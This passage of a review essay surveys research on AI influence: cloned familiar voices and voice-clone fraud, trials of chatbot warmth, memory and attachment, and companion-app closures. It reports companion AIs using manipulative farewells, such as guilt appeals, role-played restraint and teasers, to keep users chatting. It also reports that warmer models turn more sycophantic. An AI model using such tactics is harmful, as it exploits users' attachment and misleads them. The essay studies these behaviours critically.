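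People rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, but the disagreeing model changed their opinions more. Part of that difference may be a statistical artifact, because people who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. This would look like movement toward a model that disagreed with them and away from one that agreed. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so it cannot show how much of the change came from this tendency.

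An AI that already agrees with someone on a topic also has little left to persuade them of there. The worry is that it could earn trust by agreeing about taxes, for example, and then use that trust to recommend an investment. Eder and colleagues measured opinions only on the topic under discussion, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

### The voice of someone the user knows

A known voice reminds the listener of its owner, and may evoke affection, a sense of authority or a habit of doing what that person asks. The listener could then extend some of those feelings to an AI character with the same voice (transference), as when someone takes an instant liking to a stranger who resembles a friend.

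Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, distinguish three possible outcomes, from weakest to strongest:

- In identity activation, the voice brings its owner to mind, along with memories, feelings and expectations. A student might think of the lecturer and expect the character to behave like one.
- In trait transfer, the listener's judgments of the character move toward their judgments of the owner. If the student finds the lecturer agreeable, the character seems more agreeable too.
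- In person reconstruction, the voice revives the listener's whole impression of its owner, and the character seems like that person across many traits.

Kuch and colleagues looked for the two stronger outcomes in two German-language studies. Participants first rated a real person from memory. They then watched the same animated character say the same words in a clone of that person's voice and in a clone of a stranger's voice, in random order. If a familiar voice led participants to attribute its owner's personality to the character, they should have rated the character more like the real person when it used that person's voice.

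The first study took place during a university class, with 17 students and their own lecturer's voice. Each clip lasted about 14 seconds and consisted of sentences from a hearing test. When the character had the lecturer's voice, the gap between its ratings and the lecturer's shrank from 2.56 to 1.96 points for likability, on a seven-point scale, and from 1.74 to 1.28 for agreeableness, on a five-point scale. The gap did not change significantly for competence or the other four Big Five traits. The researchers did not correct for testing seven outcomes. Neither difference would have been significant after a standard correction, which requires a P value below about 0.007, because the smallest was 0.010.

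The second study, which was preregistered, used the voices of two online creators. Of the 208 people who started it, 65 met the criteria, which included correctly naming the creator and having watched or heard their content in the past three months. The 43-second clips consisted of trivia statements.

This time the effects on likability and agreeableness did not appear. Of eight outcomes, only extraversion showed a significant effect, with the gap shrinking from 1.19 to 1.02 points (P = 0.041). If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three. Kuch and colleagues conclude that their studies support identity activation but give only weak evidence for trait transfer and little for person reconstruction.

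The second study also found no significant effect on trust, meaning that participants' trust in the character did not come significantly closer to their trust in the creator. Participants did not have to follow the character's advice or give it anything, so the result does not show whether they would have. A voice might also make a request harder to refuse without making its speaker seem more extraverted or agreeable. For example, a widower who renews a subscription to hear his wife sound pleased may know that the software has none of her character.

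The animated body may have weakened the effect. Participants often complained about its stiff face, whichever voice it used. The known voice had a further problem, because followers were used to hearing it from someone else. Three comments about the known voice and one about the unknown voice mentioned a mismatch between voice and appearance. Listeners who notice such a mismatch may start judging the imitation against the real voice they remember, instead of responding to the person it imitates. Five comments described the unknown voice as natural or pleasant, compared with one for the known voice.

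These counts are small, and neither study included a sound-only version, so the researchers could not test this explanation. If it is right, the result may not apply to a phone call, which has no body to clash with the voice, or to a video likeness whose face matches the voice.

People seem less critical of a clone of their own voice than of a clone of someone else's familiar voice. Kuch and colleagues suggest that people compare the other person's clone more strictly with the original. They also cite earlier experiments in which users liked an artificial speaker more, and behaved more trustingly toward it, when its voice resembled their own.

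They also caution that close relationships might produce different results. A lecturer and an online creator are familiar, but few people love them or would feel guilty about refusing them.

### Fraud with relatives' voices

A fraudster's voice clone has to persuade the listener that a particular person is speaking and that the speech is real. Kuch and colleagues, citing Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) and others, write that people may easily recognize whose voice was cloned but detect that it is synthetic only modestly more often than chance. People who know a voice well can notice small errors in its rhythm or accent. This should help relatives detect a clone, though probably less when the caller is crying on a bad line.

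Listeners also have few definite signs of a fake voice to check for, whereas someone who suspects a fake photograph can at least count the fingers. Researchers quoted in Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?* found that people relied mostly on intuition. English speakers listened for naturalness and breathing, and Mandarin speakers also mentioned cadence and pacing.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how often such fraud happens. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* cites an FBI report that counted more than 48,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing from older Americans in 2025. That category covers many kinds of impersonation, so the number of complaints about a relative's cloned voice is unknown. The count also leaves out victims who never reported the crime. Nor does it include calls that fooled nobody, so it can't be used to calculate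 a success rate.

A small experiment, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2025), used the voices of people close to the participants. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from what looked like the first person's number. The researchers concluded from the participants' responses and accounts that the calls were highly persuasive in getting people to comply. Participants thought the method would work especially well in a family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident. The only immediate defense they could see was a code word agreed within the family.

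The experiment shows that such a call can work, but 14 participants are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often. It also combined a familiar voice with a familiar number and did not compare them with a stranger's voice or an unknown number, so either the voice or the number could explain much of the effect. Trend Micro, which sells security products, says in *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) that these scams succeed even when the accent is wrong and the story has gaps. If that is right, the apparent emergency may matter more than an accurate clone.

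Fraud can show that people act on a familiar voice when they believe it is real. A mother who sends bail money because her son seems to be in jail is making a sensible decision on false information. Her response is weak evidence of what she would do if an app openly used her son's voice to recommend an insurance policy. She would know that he was not in trouble, had not recommended the policy and would not be disappointed if she refused it, so any remaining influence would have to come from the sound of the voice and her feelings about it.

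There is reason to expect some influence to remain. Participants in the early mimicry and voice experiments knew they were dealing with a computer and still responded to it socially. Wei and colleagues found no evidence that a chatbot changed people's opinions less once they knew about its hidden sensing. None of these studies involved someone the participants loved, though, and Kuch's participants became more critical when they recognized the voice.

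Ethics limits how researchers can study deceptive calls. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten phone-scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university without warning them, but did not use relatives' voices. Using them would require each relative to agree to have their voice cloned without the person being called knowing. A convincing fake emergency would frighten that person, and a debriefing might not repair the relatives' trust in each other.

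Even studies with generic voices stop early. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), the researchers asked people only to press one, to protect their privacy and well-being. They therefore could not tell whether the warnings they tested would have stopped anyone from giving away bank details later in the call.

An experiment with an openly artificial voice presents fewer of these problems because it doesn't need to deceive anyone. With permission from a parent and their adult child, researchers could clone the parent's voice and have it recommend one of two small cash gambles to the child. Other participants would get the same recommendation in a stranger's voice. Everyone would know that software had produced the speech and chosen the advice. Any difference in how often the two groups followed the recommendation would measure how much influence a parent's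 voice adds when people know it is artificial. The trial would still need care, since hearing a parent's voice from a machine could upset people, and it would be much harder to justify with the voice of someone who had recently died.

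## What makes people grow attached to an AI over weeks of use?

Unlike a parent's cloned voice, an unfamiliar chatbot can't draw on affection that someone else has earned, yet some people grow fond of one within weeks and are sad to lose it. Two large trials have examined why. In one, a warm manner that invited a bond made people more attached. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations added little in either trial, and giving it a profile of the user added little in the one trial that tested this. Repeated contact also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker.

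### How a bond forms

Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. It holds that stress or discomfort triggers an innate drive to seek out someone who seems reliable and protective. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four signs of such a bond: people seek closeness to someone, feel distress when separated from them, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to explore and pursue goals elsewhere.

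De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions, though there is least evidence for the last. Some Replika users talk to their companion every day, before bed or over lunch. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine apparent empathy with availability at any hour and almost no judgment, which people rarely find together.

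*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded more cautiously that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. Much of De Freitas's evidence comes from interviews, ratings and online posts by people who had already chosen a companion app. It shows that they feel close to the AI, but not what made them feel that way.

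Repeated contact could strengthen a bond by giving people more chances to confide. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) applies social penetration theory to chatbots. According to this theory, people grow close as they tell each other more, on more subjects and in more intimate detail. A chatbot can encourage users to confide in it, and it can invent personal details to share in return.

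People may also keep seeking something they enjoy less than they used to. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes "liking" a drug, the pleasure of taking it, from "wanting" it, the motivation to get it. According to the theory, wanting depends on the brain's dopamine systems, which repeated use makes more sensitive in vulnerable people, so the wanting grows although the liking does not. The distinction can be useful for chatbots even if they are nothing like drugs. Someone might find the conversations a little duller each week and still feel worse about losing them. A company that only asked users how much they enjoyed each chat would miss this.

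### A month with a warmer or colder model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured enjoyment and attachment in two trials with 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

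The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the AI was, meaning how far it invited a bond. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have lived through things, confides in the user and shows an interest in the relationship. To control this manner they used a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that invites a bond with one that keeps its distance. From these they computed one extra list of numbers, v, to add at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. If A stands for the model's own numbers at that layer, the steered model continues with

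A + λv

where λ is the dose. A positive dose makes the model warmer and more personal, a negative dose makes it colder and more formal, and at zero it behaves as usual. Participants each got one of five doses at random: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

The trial steered the model instead of giving it a written instruction to be warm, which would have been simpler, because users can persuade a model to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, though it was tested at slightly higher steering strengths than the trial used.

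The table compares people who used the warmer models (0.5 and 1) with people who used the colder ones (−0.5 and −1), either over the month or at its end.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference with warmer models, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood (perceived understanding) | +10.3 |
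| Relying on the AI for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

People enjoyed the warmer models less as the month went on. In the first conversation, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder models. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warmer models had lost some appeal and the colder ones had gained some. But separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all groups, while perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster at higher doses.

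Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking. They measured separation distress by agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Most of the rise came in the fourth week, when the conversations were ending for good. Until then, participants knew they would be back on Monday, so the same statement may have meant something milder. The ending doesn't explain why people with warmer models were sadder on average, since everyone faced it, but it weakens the evidence that the sadness built up steadily. Sadness at an ending also differs somewhat from the craving that Robinson and Berridge describe.

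Other measures are also consistent with growing attachment. A month with a warmer model made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra unpaid time. In the month-long trial, 44% of participants accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as among people who had only one session. The rate of goodbyes did not differ overall between warmer and colder models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

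The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress had risen or fallen. About 23% liked the AI less over time but grew sadder about losing it, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. When people who discussed personal matters with a warmer model were compared with people who debated policy with a colder one, the difference was one more for every 11. The researchers counted even a slight change as a rise or fall, so many of these people may have been far from dependent in the everyday sense.

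### The effects of more warmth

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest at a dose of 0.5, and the full dose put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because tests before the trial showed that the warmest version still wrote coherently.

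To see where commercial models fall on this scale, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from the ordinary Llama model to the dose at which attachment peaked. This comparison relies on an AI's grades for short replies, and two models with the same score might affect people differently. It also excludes models released in 2026.

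The trial suggests one reason for the trend. Developers usually train on ratings from single conversations, which is when warmth has its greatest advantage. The same people would rate warmth less favorably after twenty conversations.

Some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from the model agreeing with users. Steering the model toward relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though participants experienced a somewhat narrower range of doses. Eder and colleagues found that people trusted a model more when it shared their opinion, so a model that is both warm and agreeable could win people over through either trait. Separating the two effects would require a version that is affectionate but willing to disagree.

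The warmer manner brought no measurable benefit to people's emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and in social health 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10), so any benefit was at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. People did feel slightly better just after talking with a warmer model, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect also shrank over the month.

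The researchers had half the participants talk about personal matters such as health and relationships, and the other half debate UK policy. Personal conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points, more than the warmer manner did. Participants who had them also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in the single-session trial, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

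### Memory and personal profiles

Kirk and colleagues also gave half the participants a model with memory. GPT-4o summarized each conversation, and from the second day the model received the summaries with instructions to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose model had memory answered 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 for the others.

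Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, or on their emotional and social health. It did move people 3.0 points toward seeing the AI as a friend, about a fifth of the effect of a warmer manner, and 4.5 points toward seeing AI as conscious. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory increased some signs of a closer relationship but mostly made no difference.

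A warm manner may make people feel known even when a model has no memory of them. Among participants whose model remembered nothing, those with a warmer version rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a colder one.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial focused on personalization. On each of five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third's had a profile written from a long questionnaire on the participant's personality, habits and life events.

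People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, whichever version they had. The increase was about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Average closeness was 4.16 with no personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. Judging by the standard errors, personalization could have added up to about 0.3 points, half the increase over the five days, without the trial detecting it.

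Personalization made more difference to how people treated advice and information. The researchers corrected for the number of tests only on outcomes they had chosen in advance. The other results are exploratory, so some may be flukes.

| Outcome | Memory, compared with no information | Profile, compared with no information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | No difference | No difference | Planned |
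| Accepting impossible suggestions from the AI | No difference | No difference | Planned |
| Self-rated depth of disclosure | No difference | No difference | Planned |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No difference | Higher | Planned, but with a changed analysis |
| Willingness to follow advice after the first session | Lower | Lower | Exploratory |
| Accepting plausible suggestions from the AI | Higher | No difference | Exploratory |
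| Personal details in the user's messages | Number rose faster | No clear difference in average number | Exploratory |

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first resent advice from a machine that already seems to know them. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers point out that both personalized chatbots also had extra instructions on tailoring their replies, and these may have made the advice less welcome. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and the group whose chatbot had a profile of them largely caught up.

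People whose chatbot had memory came to reveal personal details at a faster rate, but did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. This result is relevant to privacy because, if it holds up in a planned test, people may not notice how much more they are telling a system that remembers.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the groups whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had no information about them, but not in the group whose chatbot had a profile from a questionnaire. They speculate that a chatbot using a questionnaire feels more like a machine than one that recalls yesterday's conversation, and so is less likely to replace a person. They did not test this explanation, and the trial had no comparison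 group that talked to people or had no conversations at all.

### Heavy users and voice

Both trials mostly measured people who had a set number of short conversations. When people decide for themselves how much to talk, emotional use is concentrated among a few. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affectionate language and requests for emotional support. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

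Some of these users had written custom instructions telling ChatGPT about themselves and how to reply. Their conversations showed emotional signs about as often as other users' did. This comparison also shows no link between tailoring and emotional use, but it is weaker evidence than a trial because people chose whether to write instructions.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then ran a four-week trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them at random to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice.

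People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than people who used it less. The analysis adjusted for their scores at the start, but the researchers did not set how long people talked, so someone whose month was going badly might have talked more for that reason.

Among people who spent the same amount of time, those using either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those using text. This advantage faded with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. But voice users also spent longer with the chatbot, at 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. If a voice makes people talk longer and talking longer makes them more dependent, then comparing people who spent equal time misses part of the harm. Using classifiers, Phang and colleagues also found more emotional cues in ChatGPT's text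 replies than in those of either voice, so what the text version wrote may have fostered dependence.

A later experiment instead asked 625 active users to give up AI assistants, including ChatGPT, for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The longer break made people less lonely, and the effect was still present two weeks after they started using AI again. They also spent more time with other people, partly because they asked them for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants. AI use can therefore reduce contact between people without anyone becoming attached to the AI, so a link between heavy use and loneliness is not by itself evidence of attachment.

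### How far the trials can be generalized

Memory hardly affected how close participants felt to the AI or how much they liked it. This finding is fairly solid for systems like these, because two research teams tested it by assigning memory at random, and participants did notice the memory. The evidence on the AI's manner comes from only one trial, but the trial was large and the effects varied with the dose.

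The effect of exposure is harder to judge, because everyone in the DeepMind trial had the same five sessions, and Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to one session or twenty. The two trials also seem to conflict, since closeness rose over five days in the DeepMind trial, while participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to feel less connected and less understood over four weeks. The results could both be right, because closeness might grow during the first week and then fade. Kirk and colleagues first asked about connection at the end of that week, after about as many sessions as in the whole DeepMind trial.

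Neither trial let people choose or design their AI. Someone who has picked a companion's face and written its backstory may respond differently from a paid participant using an unnamed text assistant. In a pilot, the DeepMind team's chatbot had sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers instructed it not to do this in any group. A companion app could combine memory with an instruction to escalate emotion. Kirk's trial did include warm models with memory, but its main comparison averages them with the cold ones.

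Memory may also take longer to affect attachment. Twenty short conversations produce little shared history compared with a year of talking to an AI through a divorce. Neither trial removed the AI's memory after someone had come to rely on it. Doing so might reveal an attachment that adding memory did not.

The longer studies also have weaknesses. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. Talking with an AI about personal matters had increased attachment during those weeks, but not self-reported dependency. A year later, people with stronger motives for using AI of any kind had more trouble controlling their use. Turning to AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. But part of that overlap comes from the questionnaire for problematic use, which asks about turning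 to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers people who had chosen their own characters. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for the loss of nearly two-thirds of the original group. However, a survey cannot rule out that people turned to their characters because their lives were getting worse.

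All of these studies relied on volunteers, and the two trials of AI memory recruited only adults and used only text. Those trials provide little evidence about teenagers, or about an AI that remembers past conversations and also has a voice or a face.

### Caring for the AI

People can also become attached by looking after someone. De Freitas distinguishes the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort, from the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. An AI companion can appear to ask its user for help, which a celebrity or a favorite object can't do. A user who wants to leave then has two reasons to stay: they would lose a source of comfort and abandon a character that seems to need them. Some companion apps make such appeals when users try to say goodbye.

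De Freitas draws two predictions from this. First, if researchers make people more attached to an AI, for instance through personalization, repeated contact or mutual self-disclosure, its displays of distress should keep them in the conversation longer. Second, guilt or a sense of responsibility toward the AI should help explain why some users spend less time with other people, even after accounting for how much comfort they get from it. Nobody has yet tested either prediction. Given the results of the two trials, an experimenter who tested the first by adding memory might find no effect, and would do better to vary the AI's manner.

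Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could show whether people who have grown attached to an AI find the AI harder to refuse. Every week, participants discussed with their assigned model whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to carry on with the study. The researchers plan to report those results in a separate paper.

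## What have companion apps done with their users' attachments?

Companies run companion apps for millions of people, and some of what they have done with their users' attachments is on record. When users say goodbye, several popular apps often plead with them to stay. Replika changed its companions' behavior in 2023, and ByteDance and Alibaba shut down user-made characters in China in July 2026. Character.AI is selling its platform, including its users' characters and chats, through a US bankruptcy court. Families have also blamed chatbots for several deaths.

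Only some of these cases involve tailored personas. The pleas to stay came from characters that had almost no information about the user. But the people who mourned a companion had often spent months or years shaping it, on a system the company could change or switch off.

### Keeping users from leaving

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations and found that users explicitly said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones. An app can therefore detect when these users are about to leave and respond.

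To test how six popular apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In the abstract, the researchers call these 1,200 "real farewells", although the goodbyes came from GPT-4o rather than from people.

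On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, for an average of 37.4%. That average comes from the latest version of the paper, and other figures are in circulation because it has been revised. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on well-being and operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

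To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Everyone then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages from the user, on average | Further time, in seconds |
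|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Has one more thing to say (fear of missing out) | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play (coercive restraint) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of getting no answer (pressure to respond) | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon (premature exit) | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to need the user (emotional neglect) | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
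| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit's percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times, comes from the promise of one more thing, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The ratio is large because people who got a polite farewell hardly ever wrote back. In absolute terms, the promise added about three messages and 82 seconds.

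Participants then rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie promised one more thing. Under every tactic, anger helped explain why participants sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers had expected little guilt after such a short acquaintance, so the finding on guilt is weak evidence about people who have talked with a companion for a year.

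The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite to the chatbot. When the chatbot said it feared being left alone, one participant reassured it: "You have been more than enough." Some people evidently feel they owe a chatbot the courtesy they would show a person, even when they want to go.

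The experiment has two limits. Participants were told to say goodbye, so many of them may have had nowhere else to be. In addition, the polite farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies left it open. An ordinary friendly question about someone's evening, which the experiment didn't include, might also have kept people talking. The most effective reply was the least emotional of the five. The claim to need the user, which comes closest to emotional leverage, added only about 26 seconds.

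A plea may also hurt a company more than it helps. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. Managers who look only at session length would miss this effect.

The audit did not test tailoring. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations so that nothing carried over, and the pleas appeared by default after only four exchanges. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to design, but the audit can't show that anyone designed the pleas. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without being told to, and the researchers talked to popular characters on Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, many of which other users may have written. An app with a long memory could also learn which appeal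 delays a particular person. Detecting that would require an audit that follows the same accounts for weeks.

### Changing the companion

Replika's companions used to engage in erotic role-play. In February 2023 the company removed the feature, and companions began refusing advances they had accepted the day before. De Freitas and colleagues describe the users' reaction as "grief-like".

An earlier paper by De Freitas and others, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, studied this reaction and found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, as if the company had replaced it with someone else. This feeling predicted how much they mourned the old companion and how far they devalued the new one. The following month, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

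Replika's users still had the name, face and backstory they had given their companion, but many no longer saw it as the same companion. This fits the controlled trials, in which an AI's manner affected attachment more than its memory did. The comparison is imperfect because the users also lost a feature they valued for its own sake and may have felt rejected. A change that made companions colder without removing any feature would be a better test.

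Yang's *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* describes young people in China writing eulogies for AI partners that felt colder and less familiar after updates. OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it retired GPT-4o, although it sold the model as a general assistant. A company can change a companion's character without meaning to, since an update that improves a model's answers may also alter its tone.

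Replika's users had tailored their companions themselves, but when the companions' behavior changed, no setting could bring back the old behavior. Designing a companion therefore gives a user little control over whether it stays the same.

### Closing it down

Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Alibaba's Qwen are general chatbots that, until July 2026, also let people create characters with their own names, personalities and ways of speaking. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026. The last published count of Doubao's characters was more than 8 million in May 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users.

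On July 3, Doubao told users that the characters would go offline on July 15. The next morning, Qwen announced that it would disable its humanlike and user-made characters on July 10, after which users could no longer open their old conversations. Chen (2026) notes in *Are we human?* that Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", but it coincided with new national rules on AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction.

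Despite the rules, adults in China can still build AI companions on Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate app for AI characters, or on a rival app, Xingye, according to The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026). ByteDance offered to move Doubao's characters to Maoxiang. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, suggested that the companies behind the closures also wanted to invest less in features with limited commercial prospects.

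ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She never got to say goodbye. Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student, had built a boyfriend on Doubao over more than a year. She cried every day for a week, according to *Epidemi af hjertesorg rammer Kina* (Madsen, 2026), a Danish summary of reporting by the technology magazine Rest of World. Unlike many of the apps in the farewell audit, her companion had told her that he wanted her to move on.

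One woman who spoke to Sixth Tone had based her character on a former boyfriend whom she wanted to talk to but couldn't. She entered his background, personality and speech habits, and uploaded recordings of his voice. By the time of the shutdown, she and the character had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She described it as "him and me in a parallel universe", where she could say things she had bottled up.

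Over time the character became less like him. It was more attentive than he had been and always available, and she came to value it above her real memories of the relationship. She also felt addicted and found that the conversations made her cling to the past. Her case suggests that a user may at first feel affection for a copy because of the person it imitates, then become attached to the copy itself. The laboratory studies of known voices were far too short to detect this.

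After the closure she moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for another version of her ex on a different platform, but neither felt the same. Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers are not connected, and other users doubted that a transferred character would be the same one they knew. Users can copy a backstory and a voice recording to a new app, but not the old model's way of responding, which gave the character some of its apparent personality.

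Users also disputed official accounts of what they could keep. Ma and Zhang report that Doubao users could view and export their conversations until October 15, when the company would delete them. The Next Web cites a user who complained that there was no easy way to export chats, and notes that China's rules give people no right to take their data with them. Both accounts may be accurate if the export tool was awkward or incomplete.

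Some users deleted the apps in protest, uploaded old chats to other services or urged one another to phone the authorities. A doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship told Sixth Tone that platforms that shut down a character should give users ways to mourn it, save memories and move it elsewhere. She also argued that people can recover only when others acknowledge their distress.

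These accounts come from people whom journalists sought out because they were upset, and some reports may overlap. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old surnamed Li who had also talked with a companion for about two years, so she and Li Linlin could be the same person. The reports show that losing a user-built companion can hurt badly, but nobody has published a survey of how many users grieved, how long their grief lasted, or how many were not much bothered.

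### Did the companions help?

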